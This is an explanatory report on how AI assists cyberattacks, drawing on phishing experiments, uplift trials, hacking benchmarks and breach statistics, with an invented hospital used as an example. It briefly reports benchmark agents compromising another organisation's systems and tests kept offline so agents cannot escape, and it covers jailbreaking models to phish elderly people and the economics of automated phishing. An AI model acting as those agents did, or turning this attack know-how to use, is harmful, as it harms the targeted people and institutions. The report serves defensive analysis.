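# AI-assisted cyberattacks and the stability of institutions: the evidence from tests, statistics and reported incidents

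## How a cyberattack proceeds and what it means to destabilise an institution

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter, misuse or disable a computer system without its owner's permission. The attackers, whom security specialists call threat actors, may be individuals, criminal groups or state bodies. In an AI-assisted attack, a language model does some of the work, such as drafting a deceptive email, searching a program for flaws or writing malicious code. Developers can also connect a model to tools to make an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. An agent can run commands on a network itself, whereas a chatbot can only suggest them.

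So far AI has mainly sped up methods that attackers already used. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, observed that most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). In *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by the incident-response firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions that year still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

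Banks, utilities, hospitals and governments already face regular attacks, and more attacks would do them more harm. The claim that automation could leave such an institution unable to do its work is stronger. Judging it requires some knowledge of how an attack unfolds, because AI helps with some parts far more than with others.

### An attack on a hospital, phase by phase

Security specialists usually describe an attack as a chain of stages. The idea goes back to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, in which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin sought a way to counter well-funded intruders whose campaigns ran for years. Lockheed Martin's version has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file or code), delivery, exploitation, installation of a lasting foothold, command and control (steering the captured machines from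 outside), and finally the actions that achieve the attacker's goal. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one stage.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the chain to language models in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI lies in reducing those requirements.

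In this invented example, a criminal gang wants a ransom from a regional hospital with 300 beds, an emergency department and a small IT team. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, found a financial motive in 99% of healthcare breaches.

The gang begins by choosing a target from a list of several hundred organisations. It wants one with outdated software exposed to the internet and enough money to pay. A language model can compile a file on each candidate from staff directories, job adverts and public lists of software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues recorded threat actors using AI to research published flaws and the infrastructure of target organisations. An agent could compile these files for the whole list overnight. The hospital ranks near the top partly through bad luck, because it runs a remote-access product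 in which someone has just found a flaw.

The gang can get in by using that flaw, logging in with a stolen password, or phishing, which means deceiving a person by message into giving up access, data or money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target. In Verizon's healthcare cases, attackers entered through software flaws in 20% of breaches, phishing in 14% and misused credentials in 11%. A model can write a convincing message to the payroll clerk and help adapt code to the flaw, but success also depends on whether the clerk is suspicious and whether the IT team has already installed the fix.

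The gang might also buy access from another group. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He attributes this to closer cooperation, as the first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in. Attacks can therefore become much faster for reasons that have little to do with AI.

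One captured computer is rarely worth a ransom, so the intruders look for administrators' accounts and the servers that hold patient records. This takes a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones, and language models have been weak at such tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that they typically failed by issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, or getting stuck on simple errors until a person stepped in. The intruders' success also depends heavily on how the hospital set up its network years earlier. If the payroll computer can connect directly to the records server, even an unskilled intruder may be able to reach the records.

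Then the gang copies patient files and runs ransomware, software that scrambles data so that the owner cannot use it without a key. AI can help by picking out the most damaging documents from a large set of stolen files, a use that Rodriguez and colleagues also observed. People still usually decide how much to demand and whether to bargain. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment was $139,875. Ransomware groups have responded to refusals by attacking the systems victims need to recover. Kutscher describes them targeting backups and the systems that manage user accounts, which leaves the victim to pay or rebuild.

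Ransomware is obvious once it runs, but the hospital would much rather detect the intruders before then. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time; otherwise an outsider told them. A fast AI agent could finish its work before the IT team reads the alerts, but it may also leave more traces. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) notes that the tools Google studied gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces.

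Of the stages of an attack, recovery depends least on the attacker's AI. The hospital has to rebuild its machines, restore its data and treat patients in the meantime. How well it does this depends on whether it kept a copy of its data out of the intruders' reach, whether its nurses have practised working on paper, and whether the hospital in the next town can take its ambulances. The neighbouring hospital cannot take them if it is under attack in the same week, which is one reason the number of simultaneous attacks matters as well as the skill behind each.

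### Flaws, fixes and the delay between them

The flaw in the hospital's remote-access product is a vulnerability, a fault in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. Publicly known vulnerabilities are listed in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, where each entry is called a CVE. The CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that each entry's identifier lets different parties be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The catalogue is narrower in scope than the everyday word. Its definition, which the US standards agency NIST reproduces in *Vulnerabilities*, covers weaknesses in the logic of software and hardware components, so there will be no CVE for an old administrator account that a hospital leaves open, even though that is also a vulnerability.

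A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. An n-day is already public and usually has a fix, which many users have not yet installed. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* sets out several competing definitions of "zero-day". Some depend on whether the vendor knew of the flaw and others on whether a fix existed, so two organisations can correctly count different numbers of zero-days in the same year.

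A published fix (a patch) protects those who install it, but it can also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions. According to Matthews, Google found a criminal system in 2026 that automatically examined new updates, worked out which flaws they repaired and built attacks on computers that had not yet installed the updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already warned in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

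Defenders are much slower. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The delay in installing a patch matters more than the delay in writing an exploit. Suppose an exploit for the hospital's flaw appears five days after the patch, and the hospital installs the patch on day 43. It is exposed for 38 days. If AI brings the exploit forward to day one, the exposure grows to 42 days, about a tenth more. If the hospital patches on day three, the exposure falls to two days even against the faster attacker. Faster exploits alone therefore change little for a slow organisation, but AI may have a larger effect if attackers who once had time to write exploits for a few flaws can now write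 them for many.

Faster patching cannot stop attacks that begin before a patch is available. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability is now minus seven days, meaning that exploitation starts on average a week before the patch is released. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that organisations should assume intruders will get in, and prepare to detect and contain them.

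Organisations cannot install every update at once. This is especially difficult for hospitals, which must take a scanner or records system out of service to update it. The Record reported in May 2026 that Ollie Whitehouse, the UK centre's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession. In response to this problem, CISA issued a directive to US federal civilian agencies in June 2026 that ranks flaws by urgency. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists the four criteria: whether the flaw faces the public internet, whether attackers have already exploited it, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must fix the most urgent flaws within three days. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities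 had that deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

### Three degrees of automation

The term "AI-powered attack" can refer to attacks that differ greatly in how much of the work AI does. At the lowest level, AI advises a person. A gang member asks a chatbot how a product works or has it polish an email, then carries out the attack. At the middle level, AI carries out tasks that a person sets. The gang tells an agent to map the hospital's network, reads the result and chooses the next task. At the highest level, AI runs the whole attack. Someone supplies an aim and perhaps a list of targets, but nobody directs or approves the individual steps.

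The last two are easy to confuse. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, proposes a finer scale of six levels, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. He counts anyone who can veto the system's output at any point, even afterwards, as part of the system. His example is a commercial product that topped a leaderboard for reporting software flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed the reports before submitting them. His top level requires AI to handle every security task in all conditions, so an agent can run one attack from start to finish and still fall well short of it.

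An AI company reported in November 2025 that a threat actor had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. This is the middle degree of automation, because people made the critical decisions, and a small share of the effort can involve most of the judgement. The International AI Safety Report stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, but Google reported one in November 2026. This does not clearly contradict the NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because the system Google found targeted flaws that already had fixes.

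A more automated attack is not necessarily a more severe one. A skilled team that takes advice from a chatbot may do far more damage to one hospital than an unattended agent exploiting old software flaws. Full automation removes the limit that human attention puts on how many attacks a group can run at once.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A report of "an attack on a hospital" may describe anything from a blocked email to a closed emergency department. There are four outcomes to distinguish, and each requires different evidence to establish.

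| Outcome | At the invented hospital | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attack | The gang probes the remote-access system or writes to the payroll clerk | Network logs, blocked messages, or an AI company's records of what the attacker asked its model to do |
| Successful intrusion | The gang is inside the network without authorisation | Forensic examination of how it got in and what it reached |
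| Interrupted service | Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go elsewhere | The hospital's own records of downtime, cancellations and diverted patients, set against a normal week |
| Institutional destabilisation | A year later wards remain closed, or residents who need care stay away | Measures of capacity and public confidence from before and long after, ideally compared with similar hospitals that escaped attack |

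An attack can produce one of these without the next. Spies may stay in a network for months without interrupting anything. Criminals can knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, without entering the network behind it. Verizon defines an *incident* as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and a *breach* as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data. Of the 1,492 healthcare incidents in its 2026 report, 1,438 were breaches. These figures don't show how many hospitals cancelled operations.

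Institutional destabilisation means a lasting loss of an institution's ability to do its essential work, or of the public confidence it needs to do it. Because the loss must be lasting, a hospital that works on paper for two weeks and then returns to normal has not been destabilised, even if patients came to serious harm in the meantime. The importance of public confidence varies between institutions. Patients with only one hospital within reach will probably keep coming whatever they think of its computers, whereas a bank can fail in days if enough depositors withdraw their money. People's behaviour after an attack is better evidence of their confidence than what they tell a pollster in the week it happens.

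### The kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. Controlled experiments measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it, but their tasks are short and artificial. Benchmarks score models on separate skills, often with capture-the-flag tasks, which involve retrieving a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Scores on one set of tasks are a poor guide to performance on another. The International AI Safety Report mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one. Trials on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, test longer stretches of an attack, though often without active defenders. Statistics on breaches and vulnerabilities describe the real world but seldom isolate AI's part, since a rise may reflect better detection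 or different reporting rules, which Verizon cautions about for comparisons between industries. Case reports from AI companies and incident responders describe real attacks, but these organisations choose which cases to publish, and AI companies cannot see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Past disruptions of hospitals and governments are the best record of what institutions can withstand, but most of them happened before capable AI agents existed. Theoretical arguments can identify ways in which automation might overwhelm an institution, but the other kinds of evidence are needed to judge how likely each one is.

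## Experiments on phishing and on people helped by AI

Researchers can test phishing by sending people a message with a harmless link and counting who clicks. Testing whether AI helps someone break into a network is harder, since it takes volunteers, a practice target and hours of each person's time. The phishing experiments are therefore larger, and their results are clearer.

### Emails written by AI

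Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested automated spear phishing on 101 people recruited through flyers and university mailing lists. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know their clicks would be tracked. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

The control group received an ordinary spam message, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked. Human experts wrote a single message about research positions for the second group, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI agent searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, then composed and sent an individual email, and 54% clicked. A person could correct the agent's work before it reached the fourth group, and 56% clicked.

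The AI emails beat the control by 42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 65 points, so the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they matched the human experts' emails is much weaker. With about 25 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a true lead of 28 points for the experts to one of 27 points for the AI. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and they found one, but the sample was too small to establish that the two methods work equally well.

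It is also unclear how much of the 42 points came from AI, because the control email differed from the others in topic and tone as well as in its lack of personal detail. The agent also had some help, because participants had stated their university and field when they signed up. It found accurate and useful information on 88% of them and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Some of the rest may never have opened the email, so the click rate among those who did may have been higher.

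The topic of a phishing email can by itself greatly affect how many people click. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent to 19,789 employees over eight months of 2023. A fake Outlook password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, a fake dress code 28% and a fake vacation policy 31%. In a typical exercise about 10% clicked, close to the rate in Heiding's control group. Because rates varied seventeen-fold among ordinary emails, a comparison of one AI email with one human email may mostly measure the difference between their topics.

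A much larger experiment tested the effects of authorship and personalisation separately. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) collected information about some 7,700 people by searching for their email addresses. *AI Goes Phishing*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, describes four versions of the emails, which were written by hand or by AI and were either generic or personalised. Personalised AI emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing, but emails crafted by people did best. This is better evidence of how AI compares with skilled writers than the tie among Heiding's small groups, but the researchers used only simple models that they ran on their own machines, and stronger models might close the gap. The participants had also received security training and knew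 they were in a study, and BIFOLD expects higher click rates elsewhere. Those conditions probably lowered clicks on every version, so they may not have changed the ratio.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers (95% interval about 6% to 18%) and 4.5% of the emails. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective than ordinary scams. It also had too few clicks to rank the models. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models succeeded and none of the 40 from DeepSeek's, but the true rates could be the same. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about email and received up to three messages within days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

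### Why a click is not a compromise

Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve people who clicked as "compromised", and Ho and colleagues count each click as a failure. In a real attack, the click only opens a page, and the attacker still needs something from the visitor, usually a password or permission to install a program. The visitor may close the page. A stolen password may be useless without the code on the owner's phone, security software may block the program, and the account may not give access to anything valuable.

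Experimenters also tend to remove obstacles that a real phishing email would face before anyone could click on it. UC San Diego Health set its email system to let the simulated messages through. Twice, a misconfigured exemption for one group of employees led the system to quarantine nearly all of the group's messages. Click rates from such an exercise apply to emails that get past the filter.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many phishing clicks lead to a theft, so they borrowed one from marketing, where the median share of clicks that turn into a sale is 2.35%. Applying that figure to the invented hospital gives a rough estimate of how much the gang would gain from better emails. Suppose 300 employees receive a phishing email and 10% click. If each of those 30 clicks has a 2.35% chance of giving the gang a working login, the gang has about a 51% chance of getting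 at least one. With 2.4 times as many clicks, the chance rises to 82%. The chance rises proportionally less than the number of clicks because the gang needs only one login.

It could also keep sending emails. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees had clicked on a simulated phishing link by the end of the first month, and 56% by the end of the eighth. The share who clicked over eight rounds of ordinary emails was about the same as the share of Heiding's participants who clicked after a single AI-generated email.

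Training does little to prevent this. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of instruction, shown whenever they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error page. Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Each group had at least 3,700 people, more than the roughly 2,700 needed for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The yearly security course had no measurable effect, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue. One reason may be that people barely looked at the material, since more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Rozema and Davis (2025) reached the same conclusion in a large-scale reproduction, *Anti-Phishing Training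 (Still) Does Not Work*.

Automated filters look more promising. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written their phishing emails, to judge 363 phishing messages, and it flagged 97% of them. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A hospital could hardly work with a filter that held back 10% of legitimate emails, yet such a filter would have about a 15% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 18.

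### What a click costs

Heiding and colleagues published enough detail to compare the cost of human and automated phishing. They valued labour at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage, and allowed 30 minutes for an expert to research a target and write an email. An automated email took one minute of human attention. Sending cost one cent per message, and running the model cost another four cents.

| Method, for 1,000 messages | Cost per message | Total cost | Click rate | Clicks | Cost per click |
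|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert spends 30 minutes on each message | $17.29 | $17,285 | 54.2% | 542 | $31.89 |
| AI writes, a person checks and edits (4.4 minutes) | $2.58 | $2,584 | 56.0% | 560 | $4.61 |
| AI writes, with one minute of human attention | $0.63 | $626 | 53.8% | 538 | $1.16 |
| AI writes and sends, with no human time | $0.05 | $50 | 53.8% | 538 | $0.09 |

With one minute of attention, a click obtained by AI costs about a twenty-seventh as much as one obtained by an expert. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which the researchers used to represent a poorer country, a click costs $5.06 with an expert and $0.26 with AI. Czybik and colleagues arrived at a similar running cost, about $0.03 per personalised email.

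The comparison is somewhat unfair to the expert, whose 30 minutes of work produced one text that went to all 25 people in the group. Divided among them, the cost falls to about $0.70 per message and $1.29 per click, almost the same as the AI's. Automation saves a lot of money only when each recipient needs a different message. Heiding and colleagues expect this with larger and more varied groups, where one text would not suit everybody.

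There is also the cost of building the system, which the researchers estimate at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the US wage, an attacker would recover this after just under 1,000 emails that an expert would otherwise have written one by one.

The profit from phishing depends on how much each click earns. Heiding and colleagues assumed that each successful fraud earns $136 and tried three rates at which clicks lead to fraud, of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. A click is then worth $0.82, $3.20 or $10.74. At US wages, phishing by the expert loses money at all three rates, while phishing by the AI with a minute of human attention is profitable at the higher two. These profits are probably overestimated, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money.

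The saving matters most for small frauds. A ransomware gang could pay an expert about $5,200 to write 300 separate emails to the hospital's staff, which is less than 4% of the median ransom in Verizon's data. The cost of writing emails never protected the hospital much, though it did more to protect people with only a few hundred dollars to lose.

### Voice calls and live conversation

Unlike an email scam, which can reach thousands of people at once, a telephone scam has always needed a caller for each victim. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the figure rose to 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The best AI voices received ratings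 similar to those of human voices. The researchers estimated that human callers lose money at US wages, while several of the AI systems would roughly break even or make a profit.

These participants were judging a scenario, with no money at risk and no caller waiting for an answer. "Might comply" also includes people who were merely unsure. The percentages are useful for comparing voices and stories, but they can't be compared with click rates. Neither can ratings of how suspicious an email looks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group of participants rate AI-written spear phishing and another rate real phishing emails from an industry database, but it did not test whether anyone would click, partly for ethical reasons. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on emails with increasing amounts of workplace detail, also treats what people say they would do as a separate measure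 from what they do.

One small experiment used live conversation, which email experiments cannot reproduce. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which criminals build a romantic relationship by text before asking for money. In the experiment, 22 people each chatted with a human operator and an AI agent, believing both were human. When their partner asked them to do something, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the person. They also reported more trust in the AI, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). The gap in compliance amounts to only about six people, so its size is very uncertain, and the human operators may have been less persuasive than professional scammers.

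### People attempting attacks with AI help

The first trials of whether AI helps people hack used models much weaker than today's. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a capture-the-flag challenge using ordinary web search, then an hour on a similar one with advice from Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

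Everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to AI rather than practice. Results also varied so much between people that the trial could detect only large effects. The trial therefore offers little evidence for or against a moderate benefit, even from that model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later commissioned a stronger trial from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, between September 2025 and January 2026. The other half worked without AI throughout, so practice could not explain a difference between the groups.

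Participants had three attack chains to complete. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences in speed were not statistically significant, and the estimates for completing whole chains generally weren't either.

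With all participants pooled and about half of them succeeding, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 22 percentage points. The threshold was higher for novices, who were only some of the participants, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points among them. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, so the trial couldn't detect help that got people only halfway through them.

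The help novices got came mostly at the start. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going. Refusals slowed some people down. Half of those with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more further attempts.

A hacking competition showed a bigger gap, but the evidence is weaker. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams attempted challenges over 72 hours. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, against 46% of the others. With this many teams, the 27-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may have been more skilled or more committed. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which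 is consistent with the RAND trial's tentative evidence that novices gain most.

The RAND result was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonnet and Opus 4.6 on the same challenges using Claude Code, which lets a model run commands itself. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave them simple instructions that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In the RAND study, human participants had a chatbot and up to eight hours, and almost none finished the harder challenges.

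The earlier trial measured how well people carry out advice, a step the follow-up largely removed. However, researchers rather than novices operated the agents in the follow-up, and some beginners may still struggle to install one. The targets were also passive, with nobody watching for an intruder. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress on the target.

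## Benchmarks of separate hacking tasks

Researchers can test an AI agent without volunteers by giving it a set of practice targets and having a program score the results. They can easily repeat such a benchmark on every new model, so most figures on how fast AI hacking skills are improving come from benchmarks. Each task covers one part of an attack, such as proving that a flaw exists or using it to break in.

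### How a model earns a score

In a typical capture-the-flag task, the agent gets a short description, a computer with ordinary programming tools, and a connection to the target. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. The task ends when the agent submits the hidden string or uses up its budget, and a program checks the answer.

The budget can be time, money or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, allowed two hours per task. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, stopped each attempt once it had cost $3. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set a limit of 2.5 million tokens for the tests in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

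A short time limit can hide differences between models. When Wang and colleagues extended their limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and few more after that. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the same company, Anthropic, was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on the Cybench benchmark when one success in 30 attempts was enough, whereas Mythos Preview reached that score on the first attempt. Attackers can retry too, but a failed attempt on a real hospital may crash the server or alert the IT team.

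Some benchmarks need more than a string comparison to check a result. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the agent must produce an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. The input counts only if it crashes the version from before the fix and not the fixed version, which shows that the agent hit the right flaw. In ExploitGym, the target generates a new string for every run, so a model cannot have memorised it. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt to confirm that the agent used the assigned flaw. The researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand, and one such judge agreed with their labels on all 58, while another agreed on 56.

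Most benchmarks give no credit for partial progress, but Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, divided ten challenges into checkpoints and counted how many each model passed. The best of ten models passed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The researchers excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, so the result describes cheaper models.

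### Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitGym

These three benchmarks measure different skills. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, the hardest of which took human teams nearly 25 hours, according to AI World. Each puzzle has an intended solution, and the programs involved are fairly small.

CyberGym uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the program's code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers a crash. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The crash proves that the flaw exists but does not give an attacker control of the machine.

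ExploitGym starts from that point. It gives the agent the crashing input along with the code and the description, and the agent has to make the target run code of the agent's choosing. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 the part of Chrome-type browsers that runs JavaScript, and 193 the core of the Linux operating system. In the example of the gang attacking the invented hospital, CyberGym roughly corresponds to confirming the flaw in the remote-access product, and ExploitGym to building the exploit. Shi, Rheem and colleagues' *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers more of the defender's work, requiring agents to find each of 920 flaws, prove it exists and write a fix.

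AI World reported the Cybench scores below. The later CyberGym scores come from Tech Jacks Solutions and from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. The most recent ExploitGym score comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a competition puzzle | About 17% (an early Claude model) | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
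| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in real software | 22.0% (GPT-5) | 83.1% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026), 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into control of the program or machine | 17.5% (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 39.5% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026), 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The early and later scores are not strictly comparable. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the CyberGym paper's results come from a sample of 300 tasks, while Anthropic ran all 1,507. A score of 22% on 300 tasks has a margin of error of about five points, so sampling error cannot explain a 60-point rise.

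Differences in testing conditions matter more for ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%) in the original paper, but a month later Machine Heart gave the same model nearly double that score, 25.95%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised set of 869 tasks, with a token limit but no time limit. The revised version also keeps agents offline, partly to make it harder for them to escape the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that in an earlier run, agents attempting ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems.

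The best current score on ExploitGym is probably above 42%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark, and in November OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor.

### How much an ExploitGym score means for real targets

Wang and colleagues obtained ExploitGym's launch scores with the targets' standard protections switched off. These protections, such as placing data at unpredictable locations in memory, are meant to stop attackers from using a flaw to break in. When the researchers switched them back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The protections stopped most of the exploits, but 45 working exploits against protected software is still a lot for one model in a few hours per task.

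The models also ran without their makers' safety filters, under programmes for approved security researchers. With OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and the filters usually blocked it before it ran any commands. The scores therefore measure what a model can do for someone who has approved access or gets around the filters.

In other respects, the scores understate what the models can do. Mythos Preview captured the hidden string in 226 tasks, but 69 of those did not count because it had broken in through a different flaw from the assigned one. GPT-5.5 lost 90 successes for the same reason. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one while studying the code. The rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but a criminal could use either flaw. Each model also had only one attempt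 per task. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the maximum achievable score is unknown.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task. Including the tasks it failed, each working exploit cost about $259, far less than a typical ransom. Few models had this skill when the benchmark appeared in May 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, but none of the other four models tested, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved more than 15.

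### The time horizon method

Percentage scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they stop being informative once models approach 100%. The time horizon method instead measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks it can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI adopted it for hacking tasks.

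Researchers first assemble tasks of many lengths, from minutes to hours, and time experts on them or estimate how long experts would need. They run the model on every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds. They then fit a curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

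Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as t grows. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half. Because the logarithms have base 2, each doubling of t divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(b), whether the task goes from 10 minutes to 20 or from five hours to ten.

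Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and b is 1. On a two-hour task its chance of success is about 27%. To find the 80% horizon, set p(t) to 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Solving for t gives

t = 60 × 2^(−1.386) ≈ 23 minutes.

The model that completes hour-long tasks half the time therefore completes tasks of about 23 minutes 80% of the time. The gap depends on b. With the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 37 minutes if b were 2 and 9 minutes if b were 0.5. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would therefore be a serious mistake.

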